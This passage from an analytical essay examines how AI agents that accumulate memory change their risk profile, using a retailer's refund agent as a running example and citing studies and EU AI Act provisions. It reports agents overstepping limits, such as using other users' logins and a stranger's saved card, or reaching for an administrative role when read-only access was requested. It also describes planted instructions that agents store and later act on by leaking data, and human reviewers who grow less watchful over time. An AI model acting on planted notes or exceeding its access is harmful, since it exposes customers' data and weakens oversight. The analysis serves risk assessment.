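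The paper is a preprint under review for NeurIPS, so support from other groups matters. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the closest support in *No Attacker Needed*, which tested agents shared by several users. In their example, one user asks how many patients there were last year and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent stores this definition. When another user asks about last year, meaning the calendar year, the agent applies the stored definition without mentioning it and gives a wrong number.

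The researchers ran each later task with and without the earlier conversation in the agent's memory. The earlier conversation changed the result in 60 per cent of runs on one hospital database, 71 per cent on another, and 57 per cent on a simulated Slack workspace. These rates are high partly because the researchers wrote the misleading conventions themselves, paired them with related tasks, and used only tasks that the agent had got right without them. The agent also ran on GPT-4o, an old model. The study confirms that one harmless note can spoil another person's task, but it doesn't test whether this happens more often as the memory grows.

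This growth in leaks may be avoidable. *It Takes Two* (2026) used the profiles from *CIMemories* and trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to judge which facts suit which recipient. After 48 tasks, the untrained model had leaked about 26 per cent of the facts at least once, while the trained one stayed below 5 per cent. When Mireshghallah and colleagues instead told models to protect privacy, this worked much less well because the models tended to share either everything or nothing.

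### A warning before the agent answers

An agent can misuse a risky note only if the note is in its context, so software can look for such notes before the agent writes anything. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a warning system that reads the new message and the retrieved notes and predicts whether the answer will contain a memory-induced violation. After a warning, the system could remove the risky notes, have the agent answer without memory, or send the case to a person.

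On messages it hadn't seen before, it caught 97.0 per cent of violations at the medical practice and 98.4 per cent at the registrar's office. This share is called recall, and a high recall is easy to get with a system that warns all the time. The F1 score, which combines recall with precision, was only 0.692 and 0.573. The formula for F1 can be rearranged to give the precision:

precision = F1 × recall ÷ (2 × recall − F1)

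For the medical practice, this is 0.692 × 0.970 ÷ (1.940 − 0.692), or about 0.54. The results are approximate because the published scores are averages over eight memory designs.

| | Medical practice | Registrar |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.970 | 0.984 |
| F1 | 0.692 | 0.573 |
| Precision | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| False alarms per 100 warnings | 46 | 60 |

In real work, a much higher share of warnings would be false alarms, because violations are rarer there than among the probes. If a fifth of the test cases were violations, the system must have warned about roughly 21 per cent of the harmless cases to get a precision of 0.54. If the retailer has ten violations among 1,000 tickets a month, the system would catch nearly all ten and also give about 206 false alarms. With the registrar's figures, it would give about 359.

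Some of the warnings counted as correct were probably false too, because the system learned to predict the judge's labels and the human rejected many of those labels. After adjusting for this, roughly one in three warnings at the medical practice and one in nine at the registrar's office would have pointed to a real violation.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what the retailer does after a warning. Sending 200 extra tickets to a person each month would be expensive, but the retailer's employees already check every refund and could use the warnings to decide which ones to check more closely. Having the agent answer without memory would cost almost nothing per ticket, but on a fifth of tickets it would perform as it did in January, when it usually forgot the delivery charge. The system still did better than the alternatives in the study, including some built on American privacy rules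 for medical and student records.

### Keeping notes with their owners

Agents retrieve risky notes far more often than they misuse them, at least when the notes are logins. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) put the logins of 99 simulated users into one shared memory and gave agents tasks in AppWorld. For 84.7 per cent of the applications that the tasks needed, the top five search results included somebody else's login. Yet DeepSeek's model used another person's account in none of 60 runs with ordinary notes, and in three of 60 when the notes presented the logins as facts about the current user. A warning system that flagged every login belonging to someone else would go off almost constantly, with very little benefit.

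Agents usually used the wrong person's account when their memory contained only that person's login. In a stress test, the researchers replaced the user's own login with a stranger's, under a heading that described it as recorded in the user's earlier sessions. Each of the seven models used the stranger's account in at least 28 of 35 runs and changed something in it in four to 15 runs. When the memory also contained the user's own login, misuse by the two models tested fell from 31 runs each to one run for one model and none for the other.

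The wording of the note made a large difference. The table shows how many of 35 runs used the stranger's account.

| How the memory presents the same login | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record with no owner | 31 | 31 | 28 | 33 |
| The same record with the owner's name at the end | 23 | 28 | 15 | 10 |
| The same, plus a warning that some sessions were for other people | 1 | 16 | 6 | 0 |
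| Description of an earlier session, no owner | 9 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| The same description, beginning with the owner's name | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Across all 305 paired runs, naming the owner in the description reduced cases of misuse from 92 to one. This takes much less effort than a warning system, because the agent normally has the owner's identity available when it writes the note. However, each model completed three to five fewer tasks when it had an accurate memory in this form. Much of the misuse returned when the researchers deliberately wrote the wrong owner, so the name should come from the login system and not from the model's guess.

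The same experiment shows why an employer shouldn't judge an agent only by whether it finishes its tasks. In 29 runs, the agent passed AppWorld's official check even though it had used another person's account. In one, DeepSeek's model used a stranger's saved card to buy the earbuds its user had asked for, and the run passed all nine tests.

Names help the model choose correctly, but with a separate memory for each user, it doesn't have to choose. Of the arrangements that So and colleagues tried, only separate memories eliminated exposure. But the separation can fail. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a memory service meant to keep groups of agents apart, and about 44 per cent of searches for another group's record still found it. Another fault let an agent fetch such a record directly if it had the record's identifier. After a repair in May 2026, none of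 36 attempts succeeded.

Separate memories also block sharing that the employer wants. The refund team's delivery rule is useful because it applies to everyone's tickets, while Ann Taylor's stolen card concerns only her own ticket. One solution is to remove the personal or local parts of a note before it enters the shared memory. Yang and colleagues had a language model do this, and contamination fell from 57 to 6 per cent on the Slack tasks, but only from 71 to 33 per cent on one of the hospital databases. The notes there included program code, and a local rule can remain in the code after the model has removed it from the text.

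Stricter rules on what an agent may recall have a similar drawback. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which such a rule reduced leaks but also made the agent withhold information it was allowed to share. If the retailer tested only for leaks, an agent that refused to tell Anna Taylor about her own refund would get a perfect score.

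## How learning changes the risk profile

An agent's risk profile consists of the harms it could cause, how likely and how large each one is, and the chance that somebody catches it in time. Unsafe habits and leaks make some harms more likely, while good notes make others less likely. But an agent that makes fewer mistakes every month can still do more harm in total, because good results encourage the organization using it to give it more work and wider access, and to check it less.

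### Errors that reach the customer

In the refund case, the number of errors that reach customers in a month is

U = N × e × (1 − s × c)

Here N is the number of tickets, e is the error rate, s is the share of tickets that employees check, and c is the share of errors they catch on those tickets. The expected harm is U multiplied by h, the average harm per error. Manipulation has no separate symbol because a false note causes harm by raising e or h.

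In the original example, only the agent's memory changed. Suppose the retailer also responds to the agent's good results. In January the agent handles 1,000 tickets and gets 4 per cent of them wrong, counting small errors as well as serious ones. Employees check every ticket and catch 90 per cent of the errors. By June the error rate is down to 1 per cent, so the retailer gives the agent 5,000 tickets a month and has employees check one in ten.

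January: 1,000 × 0.04 × (1 − 1 × 0.9) = 4

June: 5,000 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.9) = 45.5

The agent's error rate is a quarter of what it was in January, yet about eleven times as many errors reach customers.

| Factor | January | June | Effect on uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets a month | 1,000 | 5,000 | × 5 |
| Error rate | 4% | 1% | × 0.25 |
| Share of errors that nobody catches | 10% | 91% | × 9.1 |
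| Uncaught errors a month | 4 | About 45 | × 11.4 |

The cut in checking adds more missed errors than the extra tickets do. Even if the agent still handled only 1,000 tickets a month, about nine errors would get through.

The retailer had a practical reason to check a smaller share of tickets. At three minutes each, the checks took 50 hours in January. Checking all 5,000 tickets in June would have taken 250 hours, more than one full-time job, while checking one in ten took 25. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents produce more work than people can properly review. If the retailer had kept checking every ticket with the same staff, tired employees might have approved refunds without reading them, which would have lowered c instead of s.

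Other assumptions give very different results. Each row below changes only what it names, and the rest is as in June.

| June with one change | Uncaught errors a month | Per 1,000 tickets |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 45.5 | 9.1 |
| Employees check every ticket and still catch 90% of errors | 5 | 1 |
| Employees check the riskiest 10% of tickets, which contain 80% of the errors | 14 | 2.8 |
| Software checks every ticket and stops 89% of errors, with no human check | 5.5 | 1.1 |
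| The agent handles 1,000 tickets and employees check them all | 1 | 1 |

January's figure was four per 1,000 tickets, so the risk to an individual customer falls in all four alternatives. The monthly total falls below January's only in the last one. With 5,000 tickets and one in ten checked, the error rate would have to drop below 0.09 per cent to bring the total back to four, an improvement of about 45-fold instead of fourfold.

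This comparison leaves out the other 4,000 tickets in January. If employees handled them with an error rate of 2 per cent and no second check, 80 of their errors reached customers. The retailer's total then falls from 84 in January to about 45 in June, and the expansion was a good decision. The expansion reduced errors only if the staff error rate was above about 1 per cent, so the retailer needs to know that rate before it can judge the agent.

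The size of each error can matter more than the number of errors. Suppose the retailer raises the agent's refund limit from £50 to £500, and the average loss per error rises from £10 to £30. Expected losses then rise from £40 a month to about £1,365, or 34 times as much.

### Which errors disappear

Memory helps most with facts that no model could work out from the task alone. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) tested this on a small codebase with two login modules that did the same job. The team had decided which one to use, but the decision was recorded only in the agent's memory. Agents picked the wrong module every time without memory and never with it. The result was the same for a strong model and a weaker one.

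The researchers repeated the test only five times. Agents guessing at random would have been right about half the time, so a failure rate of 100 per cent suggests that both models consistently picked the same module. If the researchers had made that module the correct answer, agents without memory might have passed every time. The experiment still shows that a stronger model doesn't make up for missing information about a local rule. For example, a retailer can't expect a new model to apply its practice of refunding delivery charges on damaged goods unless the model is given that rule.

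Shared notes can extend this benefit to other agents. According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), agents with a common memory can reuse procedures that have worked before instead of each rediscovering them. Some systems also record what each agent is good at and use this to assign later work.

However, an agent that learns from corrections learns mostly about the errors people notice. In January, employees caught 36 of the 40 errors. Suppose they missed the other four because the refund form didn't show them, as with refunds to customers who had already received a replacement. The agent gets no corrections for these errors, so it keeps making them at the same rate. When its overall error rate falls to 1 per cent, each 1,000 tickets contain ten errors, four of which don't show on the form. Employees who catch every visible error now catch 60 per cent of the total,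 down from 90 per cent. If they checked all 5,000 tickets in June, they would miss 20 errors, rather than the five they would miss if they still caught 90 per cent.

This is a pessimistic case. If employees missed the four errors through momentary inattention, they probably corrected similar ones on other tickets, and the catch rate would fall less.

Some evidence suggests that hidden errors are the ones that survive review. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent that returned correct code, code that failed visibly, or code with a defect that the available checks didn't reveal. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling very confident. Some ran only general checks that couldn't have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it and misread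 it. The study shows that a reviewer's confidence is a poor measure of c, but it doesn't show how many hidden defects a learning agent would leave, because the researchers planted these.

### How people check less

Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One described checking the system's work at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others said they checked only important work, which is a reasonable use of limited time. Several did not realise they had stopped paying attention until something went visibly wrong.

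Measurements from three groups of people point the same way, though some are clearer than others. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared new and experienced users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects. In a test reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each had to approve or reject one clearly dangerous command placed among ordinary ones.

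| Who | Measure | Less experience | More experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code users | Sessions in which the agent acts without asking for approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Claude Code users | Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |
| Code reviewers | Reviews that end in approval | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Code reviewers | Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Paid testers | Dangerous commands caught, early in a session and after 50 or more prompts | About 17% | About 5% |

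Claude Code users gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience, but they also interrupted it more. Anthropic concludes that they were still supervising it, but had moved from approving each step to intervening when necessary. Among the company's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, so staff may have intervened less because the agent needed less help, not because they were careless.

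But not every interruption means that someone caught an error. In Anthropic's breakdown, users supplied a correction or missing technical information in 32 per cent of interruptions, and in 17 per cent they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Some of the increase in agents' freedom may come from users changing a default setting that asks them to approve everything.

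The supervision Anthropic describes also suits writing software better than issuing refunds. A programmer can watch the agent work, stop it, and test the code before releasing it. An employee who reviews a refund after the customer has received the money is too late to stop the payment.

The code reviewers may have become more lenient, or the agents may have improved. Yu and colleagues favour the first explanation but say they can't exclude the second. In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell while approval of agents' code rose, and the typical size of the agents' submissions didn't shrink. Comments also fell most among the reviewers whose approvals rose most. However, better code would also produce more approvals and fewer comments. All the agents they compared received updates during the study, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality. When they split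 each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half, approvals rose less sharply, from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent.

The paid testers provide the clearest evidence, because the command was dangerous whatever the agent's record. Overall, they caught only 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands. People working on their own code might be more careful than testers in an artificial environment, and Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing manual approval with an automatic check. Even so, 13.6 per cent is far below the 90 per cent assumed for the refund team.

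If January's checks had caught only 13.6 per cent of errors, about 35 errors would have reached customers in January and 49 in June. That is an increase by a factor of 1.4 rather than eleven, and the risk per ticket would have fallen from about 3.5 to 1 per cent. Cutting back on such checks does little harm because they catch so few errors. A retailer should therefore measure c before relying on it, for instance by adding known errors to the tickets that employees check.

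People also supervise differently depending on what they are asked to approve. Claude Code users approved 97 per cent of requests to carry out a single action but rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented. Most of the single actions were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, but the contrast suggests that people give more thought to a few substantial decisions than to hundreds of small ones. However, an agent may not carry out a plan as written. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers took an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

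Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the commands shown to the testers, and its success rate didn't fall as sessions got longer. The company also graded real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic check. Flagged sessions aren't a random sample, and people who choose different settings may do different work, so the check may not account for the whole difference.

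The software row in the earlier table is based on this 89 per cent, but nobody has shown that software would spot wrong refunds as reliably. A command to delete a database is recognisably dangerous, whereas a refund of £44.50 looks the same whether or not the customer is entitled to it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### An agent teammate in ordinary office teams

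Most of this evidence comes from programming. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of an agent that worked with more than 20 teams in a large technology company over five months. The agent filed bug reports, scheduled meetings, summarised discussions and often acted without being asked. The researchers, who work at Google, interviewed 17 people from 11 teams, chosen to include both enthusiasts and critics.

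The people interviewed did not automatically relax over time. Many thought the agent should earn its freedom as a new colleague would, starting with easy tasks. One team gave it only low-stakes work in an internal chat, where colleagues could correct its mistakes. Others became more cautious with experience. One person learned early not to trust the agent and ignored it, while another felt obliged to watch everything it did.

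Visible mistakes probably explain much of this caution. The agent added so many mistaken comments to documents that some developers lost part of a morning to them, and it tagged a vice-president in 16 separate engineering bugs. If an agent learns to avoid such obvious mistakes, people lose a good reason to keep watching it, even if it still makes less obvious ones.

A good record on one kind of work is also weaker evidence that an agent can handle another kind than it would be for a person. One participant observed that the agent did some things very well and others very badly, which is unusual in a human colleague. An employee who handles hundreds of ordinary refunds correctly probably also understands the rules for gifts. The retailer can infer much less from the same record for its agent, so it should extend the agent's freedom one kind of ticket at a time.

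Supervision can also fall without anyone deciding to reduce it. A participant described a bystander effect in a group chat, where colleagues stopped answering requests for help because the agent's reply made it look as if somebody was dealing with the problem. A refund team could make a similar mistake if five employees share an agent and each assumes that another is checking its work. The retailer's records would still show a policy of checking 10 per cent of tickets, even if the real value of s was close to zero.

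Qadri and colleagues didn't measure how often any of this happened, and four of the 17 participants had used the agent for only a week. The agent's developers co-wrote the paper, although they didn't see the raw interviews. The study is useful here mainly because it describes established teams doing their normal work, which the experiments with testers can't do.

### Wider access and new abilities

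The agent in that study had its own account, and employees could share files with it as they would with a colleague. Each time they share something, the agent can reveal or damage more. One participant had left an unfinished poster in the team's folder and mentioned in the chat that it was going well. The agent then posted a link to the poster. It had permission to open the file, but the participant hadn't wanted anyone to see it yet.

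Permissions granted for one task usually carry over to the next. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written standing rules that let certain commands run without approval. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command, and the share of users with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether.

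The more access an agent has, the more harm a single misjudgement can do. In an incident inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account, and the automatic check stopped it. If the account Claude was working from had not had permission to grant that role, the attempt would have failed with an error message.

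The agent's notes also increase the harm a leak could do, even if leaks become no more likely. A leak from the refund agent's memory would have revealed nothing in January, but by June it could reveal thousands of customers' disputes and complaints.

Learning can also give an agent abilities that it lacked when its employer tested it. Suppose some of the retailer's older orders are in an archive that the refund agent can open but doesn't know how to search. In the January test, it fails every ticket about these orders and hands them all to an employee. In March, a colleague explains in a reply that the archive lists orders by email address. The agent saves the tip and starts handling these tickets itself. Its tools and permissions haven't changed, but it now decides a kind of ticket it has never passed a test on.

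The retailer may have been relying on that failure without realising it. If the assessment says that employees handle all old orders, readers will take this as a rule, when employees handled them only because the agent couldn't. A permission setting that blocked the archive would still have worked in March.

Chen and colleagues describe how a stored item can gain influence in stages, from an observation to evidence, then an instruction, then a rule for how to work, and finally grounds for using a tool. In the archive example, the colleague only explained where to find an order. Nobody decided that the agent should pay refunds based on what it found there, and no single step looks like giving the agent new authority.

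Tools that the agent makes for itself can have a larger effect. If the refund agent writes a script that fills in 200 refund forms at once, it can clear a backlog in minutes, but one wrong line in the script can produce 200 wrong refunds before an employee has read the first. In the experiments on unsafe habits, notes from harmless work also helped agents complete a few harmful tasks that they had previously failed.

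How much of this happens at work is uncertain. The best indirect evidence is that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and early January 2026. The growth was gradual, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that models can already work more independently than users let them. The growth may reflect users' trust, harder tasks or improvements to the product, and it doesn't show that agents gained abilities from their own notes. The typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds, and the longest ones became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Still, an agent's independence can grow a good deal without a change of model that would prompt an employer to reassess it.

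### False instructions in a shared memory

An agent that takes notes from its work can record false rules that people plant to mislead it, for example in a customer's message, a supplier's document or a web page. A colleague may also give it a false rule, either to get round a control or because of an honest misunderstanding. In the teammate study, one participant compared the agent to an intern with nine people telling it what to do.

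With memory, a saved instruction can affect many later tickets. As with leaks, the number depends on how often the agent retrieves the instruction and how often it then follows it. Suppose a false note says that a product needs no proof of purchase. If the agent retrieves the note on 2 per cent of its 5,000 monthly tickets and follows it half the time, one message affects 50 tickets a month until someone removes the note. In January, when the agent handled 1,000 tickets, the same note would have affected ten.

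Repetition makes such an error easier to discover. If employees check one ticket in ten and catch 90 per cent of the errors in those they check, each wrong refund has a 9 per cent chance of discovery, so on average they find one after about 11 wrong refunds. If they catch only 13.6 per cent, the average rises to about 74. Finding a wrong refund protects later customers only if somebody traces it to the note. Otherwise the employee corrects that one amount and the agent keeps applying the false rule.

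An agent doesn't follow every instruction it stores. Leong (2026) made this point in *Injection-Execution Dissociation* in May and published corrected figures in October. He tested 29 hosted models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated office. Each agent encountered a planted instruction in one session and could act on it in a later session by sending information to an unauthorised recipient. Leong recorded what each agent stored separately from what it did.

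Of the 29 models, 18 sent the information at least once. The results varied widely between versions from the same company. GPT-5 sent it in one of ten runs, GPT-5.1 in all ten and GPT-5.2 in five, although all three had stored the instruction every time. Newer versions were not reliably safer. Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models mostly didn't store the instruction, and when they recorded something about it, they usually recorded a warning.

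An agent can also look safe because the test never gives it a reason to act. GPT-5.4 stored the instruction in all 40 runs and sent nothing when the user asked only for a draft email. When Leong asked it to send the email, it also sent the information to the unauthorised recipient in all 20 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 also passed the first task, but failed the second in 5 and 6 of 20 runs, respectively. A retailer whose test agent only proposes refunds could miss a false note that causes harm once the agent can pay refunds.

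For these last two models, the wording of the note seemed to matter. They followed the instruction in 11 of the 17 runs in which they had stored it as a plain rule, and in none of the other 23, where the memory held a warning, a request to verify the rule first, or no mention of the recipient. This is only an association, since the same caution could explain both the wording of the note and the later refusal.

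The paper was corrected because a fault in the test software had kept the agents from storing the instruction properly, which made several models look safer than they were. GPT-5.1 failed all ten runs without the fault, but sent nothing in ten runs when Leong reintroduced it. An employer that tests its agent with a planted note should first confirm that the note is in the memory and that the agent can retrieve it.

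The figures don't estimate how often such attempts succeed at work, because Leong used simulated tools and one main scenario, and ran most models only ten times. But the figures do suggest that an employer shouldn't leave the problem to the agent's judgement. In a separate experiment with nine openly available models, standing instructions not to trust remembered rules failed to protect most of the models. Preventing the agent from looking up its notes worked for eight of the nine, but it also prevents the agent from learning from those notes.

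Limiting who can write to the memory and where each note can be used keeps more of the benefit. According to Anthropic, administrators of Claude Tag can set up separate identities for different kinds of work, so that what the agent learns in sales doesn't reach engineering. Participants in the teammate study wanted similar boundaries. One worried that something the agent had learned in a chat of 20 people would appear in a chat of 1,500. Letting only refund managers approve notes would protect the retailer from a customer's false note, but not from a manager's own mistake.

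People also need to see what the agent has stored. One of the teammate's users told it to respond less often, and it agreed, but the user had "no idea" where this had changed its memory. *MemoSync* (2026) tested a system that lets software developers inspect and change what a coding agent remembers, and control where it uses those memories. Among 132 participants, those using the system did better on their tasks than those with automatic memory or fixed settings, and the researchers detected no difference in perceived workload. The study didn't test whether people would spot a planted note. A false rule about proof of purchase can look as official as a real one, so whoever reads the refund agent's notes has to know the retailer's policy.

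## When a change calls for a new approval

In January the retailer approved an agent with an empty memory. By June the agent has thousands of notes, and the retailer has to decide whether January's approval still covers it. The case for saying that it doesn't has four premises:

1. The retailer approved the agent because of how it behaved in tests.
2. How the agent behaves depends on its state, which includes its memory.
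3. Nobody has tested the state it is in now.
4. The difference between the two states can affect safety.

If all four are true, January's tests are no longer enough to justify letting the agent work in June. The agent may still be safe, but reviewers can't tell from January's results.

The argument seems to prove too much. The agent's state changed with its first note, so on a strict reading the approval expired on the first morning, and no agent with a memory could ever stay approved. It is more useful to ask how much January's results can still tell the retailer. When no note enters the context, the agent behaves exactly as it did in the test. When a note does enter, the worst possibility is that the agent gets the ticket wrong every time. If the incoming tickets and the rest of the agent's state are the same as in January, then

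e_June ≤ e_January + ρ

Here e is the rate of serious errors and ρ is the share of tickets on which at least one untested note enters the context. January's test put the error rate below about 0.6 per cent. If untested notes enter on 1 per cent of tickets, June's rate is at most 1.6 per cent, which the retailer may be able to accept. If they enter on 80 per cent, the limit rises to 80.6 per cent, which is too high to be of much use. The true rate is probably far lower, but the retailer would need new evidence to show that.

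How often an agent uses untested notes matters more than how many it has. An agent that searches its memory on every ticket can bring ρ close to 100 per cent within days, because a search returns the most similar notes even if they aren't very similar. Its approval therefore goes out of date quickly.

### Employees, base models and permissions

Employees also learn on the job, without having to be rehired every year. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a guide written with the consultancy Capgemini, compares introducing an agent to hiring an employee, in that both are assessed, given duties and access, and supervised. But the guide limits the comparison to structure, because agents have no clear legal status, no moral responsibility and no reputation to protect.

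Employers also have better evidence about how people learn than about how agents do. Someone told to "refund it just this once" will rarely turn that into a policy, but the refund agent might, and apply it to every similar ticket from the next morning. And employers do reassess people when their duties change. A clerk who can approve refunds of up to £50 needs permission to approve £500, however much she has learned. The comparison with employees therefore shows that an agent needs a new approval when it takes on different decisions, not merely because it has learned.

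An agent needs testing with its notes even if its base model settles most of its behaviour. Models differ in how easily notes mislead them, but even Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misleading past successes didn't affect at all in one experiment, became less safe in another.

An approval also usually depends on a few specific actions. The refund agent could keep the same tone, general knowledge and refusals and still start including delivery charges in nearly every refund for damaged goods. The World Economic Forum says an agent's risk often comes from the system around the model, including its memory, but offers no measurements to support this.

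The objection from permissions is harder to answer. Suppose the payment system refuses any refund above £50 and any monthly total above £50,000. Then the agent can't pay out more than £50,000 a month, whatever it learns. But the retailer has to set this limit above what it legitimately pays, say £40,000, so an agent that learned to refund the wrong people could waste most of that money without reaching the limit. The limit also doesn't protect customers whose valid claims the agent rejects, or Ann Taylor if the agent mentions her stolen card to somebody else.

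For some work, though, limiting an agent's permissions is enough. If an employer approved an agent because the worst it could do was acceptable, the approval didn't depend on tests, so it still holds after the agent learns. An example is an agent that can only suggest headlines for an internal newsletter. This works only if the agent can't change or lose the limits. Summer Yue's agent apparently lost her instruction not to delete email, but a setting that denied it permission to delete would have stayed in force.

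Test results no longer justify an approval when untested notes start to influence decisions that the agent is permitted to make and that could do real harm. The retailer then needs new evidence about those decisions, but it doesn't have to repeat the whole assessment or switch the agent off in the meantime.

### When the EU's rules apply

The EU AI Act's rules on changes after approval apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who can get a loan. Refund handling isn't among them, so the retailer's agent is probably outside these rules.

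A new use could make the agent high-risk under the AI Act without any change to its software. For example, the retailer might start using the agent's record of corrections to rate the employees who made them. The Commission lists the management of workers as a high-risk area. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that a company becomes the legal provider of an ordinary system if it gives that system a high-risk purpose, and takes on the duties that normally fall on the vendor. Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, and both companies supported or contributed to the paper's series.

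This is harder to judge for agents, because an agent may take actions that serve a high-risk purpose even though nobody chose that purpose for it. Schnurr thinks the current rule is poorly suited to such cases. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines on classification do cover agents that coordinate linked actions, if those actions serve a high-risk purpose.

The high-risk rules don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law available on EUR-Lex, moved their start to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and managing workers, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Under the Omnibus, if a customer makes a vendor's product high-risk, the vendor must give the customer documentation, details of known failures and access for testing, unless the vendor has clearly specified that the product must not become a high-risk system.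 An employer should check for such a clause before giving an agent high-risk work.

Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that whether a system is exempt is assessed for each type and model. An agent can accumulate notes for years without a change of design, so on a literal reading, growing memory alone would never bring an older agent under the rules.

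### Does growing memory count as learning?

Under the Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the high-risk requirements, after a "substantial modification". The definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96*, covers a change after release that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 43* specifies that the new assessment is required even if the same customer continues to use the system.

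The fourth paragraph of *Article 43* makes an exception for systems that "continue to learn" after release. Changes to such a system and its performance aren't substantial modifications if the provider predetermined them during the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

Neither the definition nor the exception mentions stored notes. The official explanation, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 128*, describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". The refund agent does this when it starts to add delivery charges. Schnurr thinks the exception can cover changes that result from user interactions or feedback, which would include changes an agent makes after being corrected.

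A vendor could reply that notes are just data the system processes, like customer records, and that the system itself hasn't changed. This is convincing for a note that records an order number, but much less so for "include the delivery charge", which affects the agent in the same way as a line in its standing instructions. Schnurr counts revised standing instructions among the changes that may alter a system's risk. He also describes an employer that uses the vendor's settings page to lower the cut-off for shortlisting job applicants. This may change the risk even though the code and training data stay the same.

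So the better reading is that memory counts as learning when it changes how the agent does its job. But an employer can't rely on that yet. The Act requires the Commission to publish guidelines on substantial modification but sets no deadline, and Schnurr reported in June 2026 that they were still in preparation. The closest existing text is the Commission's draft guidance on another law, the Cyber Resilience Act. According to Schnurr, the draft's test is whether a software update introduces or increases a risk that the original assessment didn't anticipate.

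The Omnibus contains one small clue about what counts as learning. Its list of AI types, which authorities will use to accredit assessors, has one code for systems that learn from their environment and another for emerging technologies, including agentic AI. The learning code excludes systems covered by the emerging-technology code, so the drafters apparently expected some overlap. But a list for accrediting assessors doesn't settle what learning means elsewhere in the Act.

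Whether memory counts as learning may matter less for new assessments than it seems, because the general definition already excludes any change the provider foresaw. It matters more for the last part of Article 15(4), which applies only to systems that continue to learn. Developers of these systems must eliminate feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs, or reduce them as far as possible. The agent that learned from high ratings to offer unwanted refunds shows how such a loop can start.

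### What a provider can fix in advance

A vendor can set in advance which decisions an agent's notes may influence and how much the agent's performance may change, even though it cannot list the notes the agent will write at a customer's office. Schnurr stresses that learning must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment, but also observes that providers can choose how broadly to define what they assess, which is a weakness of the system. A vendor could write that its agent "adapts to customer feedback" and then claim to have foreseen everything, so a limit is useful only if a later test could show that the agent has crossed it.

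Even with good limits on one system, a permitted change can affect another. In one of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses software to score each patient's risk before surgery, and a second system uses the scores to decide when to alert the ward. An update makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients and stays within the vendor's plan. But the second system now receives scores unlike those it was tested on, so its alerts may get worse even though nobody has changed it. Agents that share a memory could affect each other in the same way. For example, if the refund agent started recording some complaints as "damage", an agent that orders replacement stock might misread them.

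Once the high-risk rules apply, both the provider and the employer will have to watch for such changes. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life. The Commission has until 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply, to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan. Article 26 requires the employer to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, inform the provider where relevant, and suspend use if it has reason to believe the system presents a risk.

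Article 26 also requires employers to keep the system's logs for at least six months. That may be too short for an agent with a memory. A rule that the agent learned from a correction in February could still affect refunds in September, after the retailer has deleted the log of that correction.

### Medical software, banks and AI developers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical software plan changes in more detail. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. The FDA's final guidance on AI-enabled devices, from December 2024, sets out the plan's three parts. The table applies them to the delivery rule.

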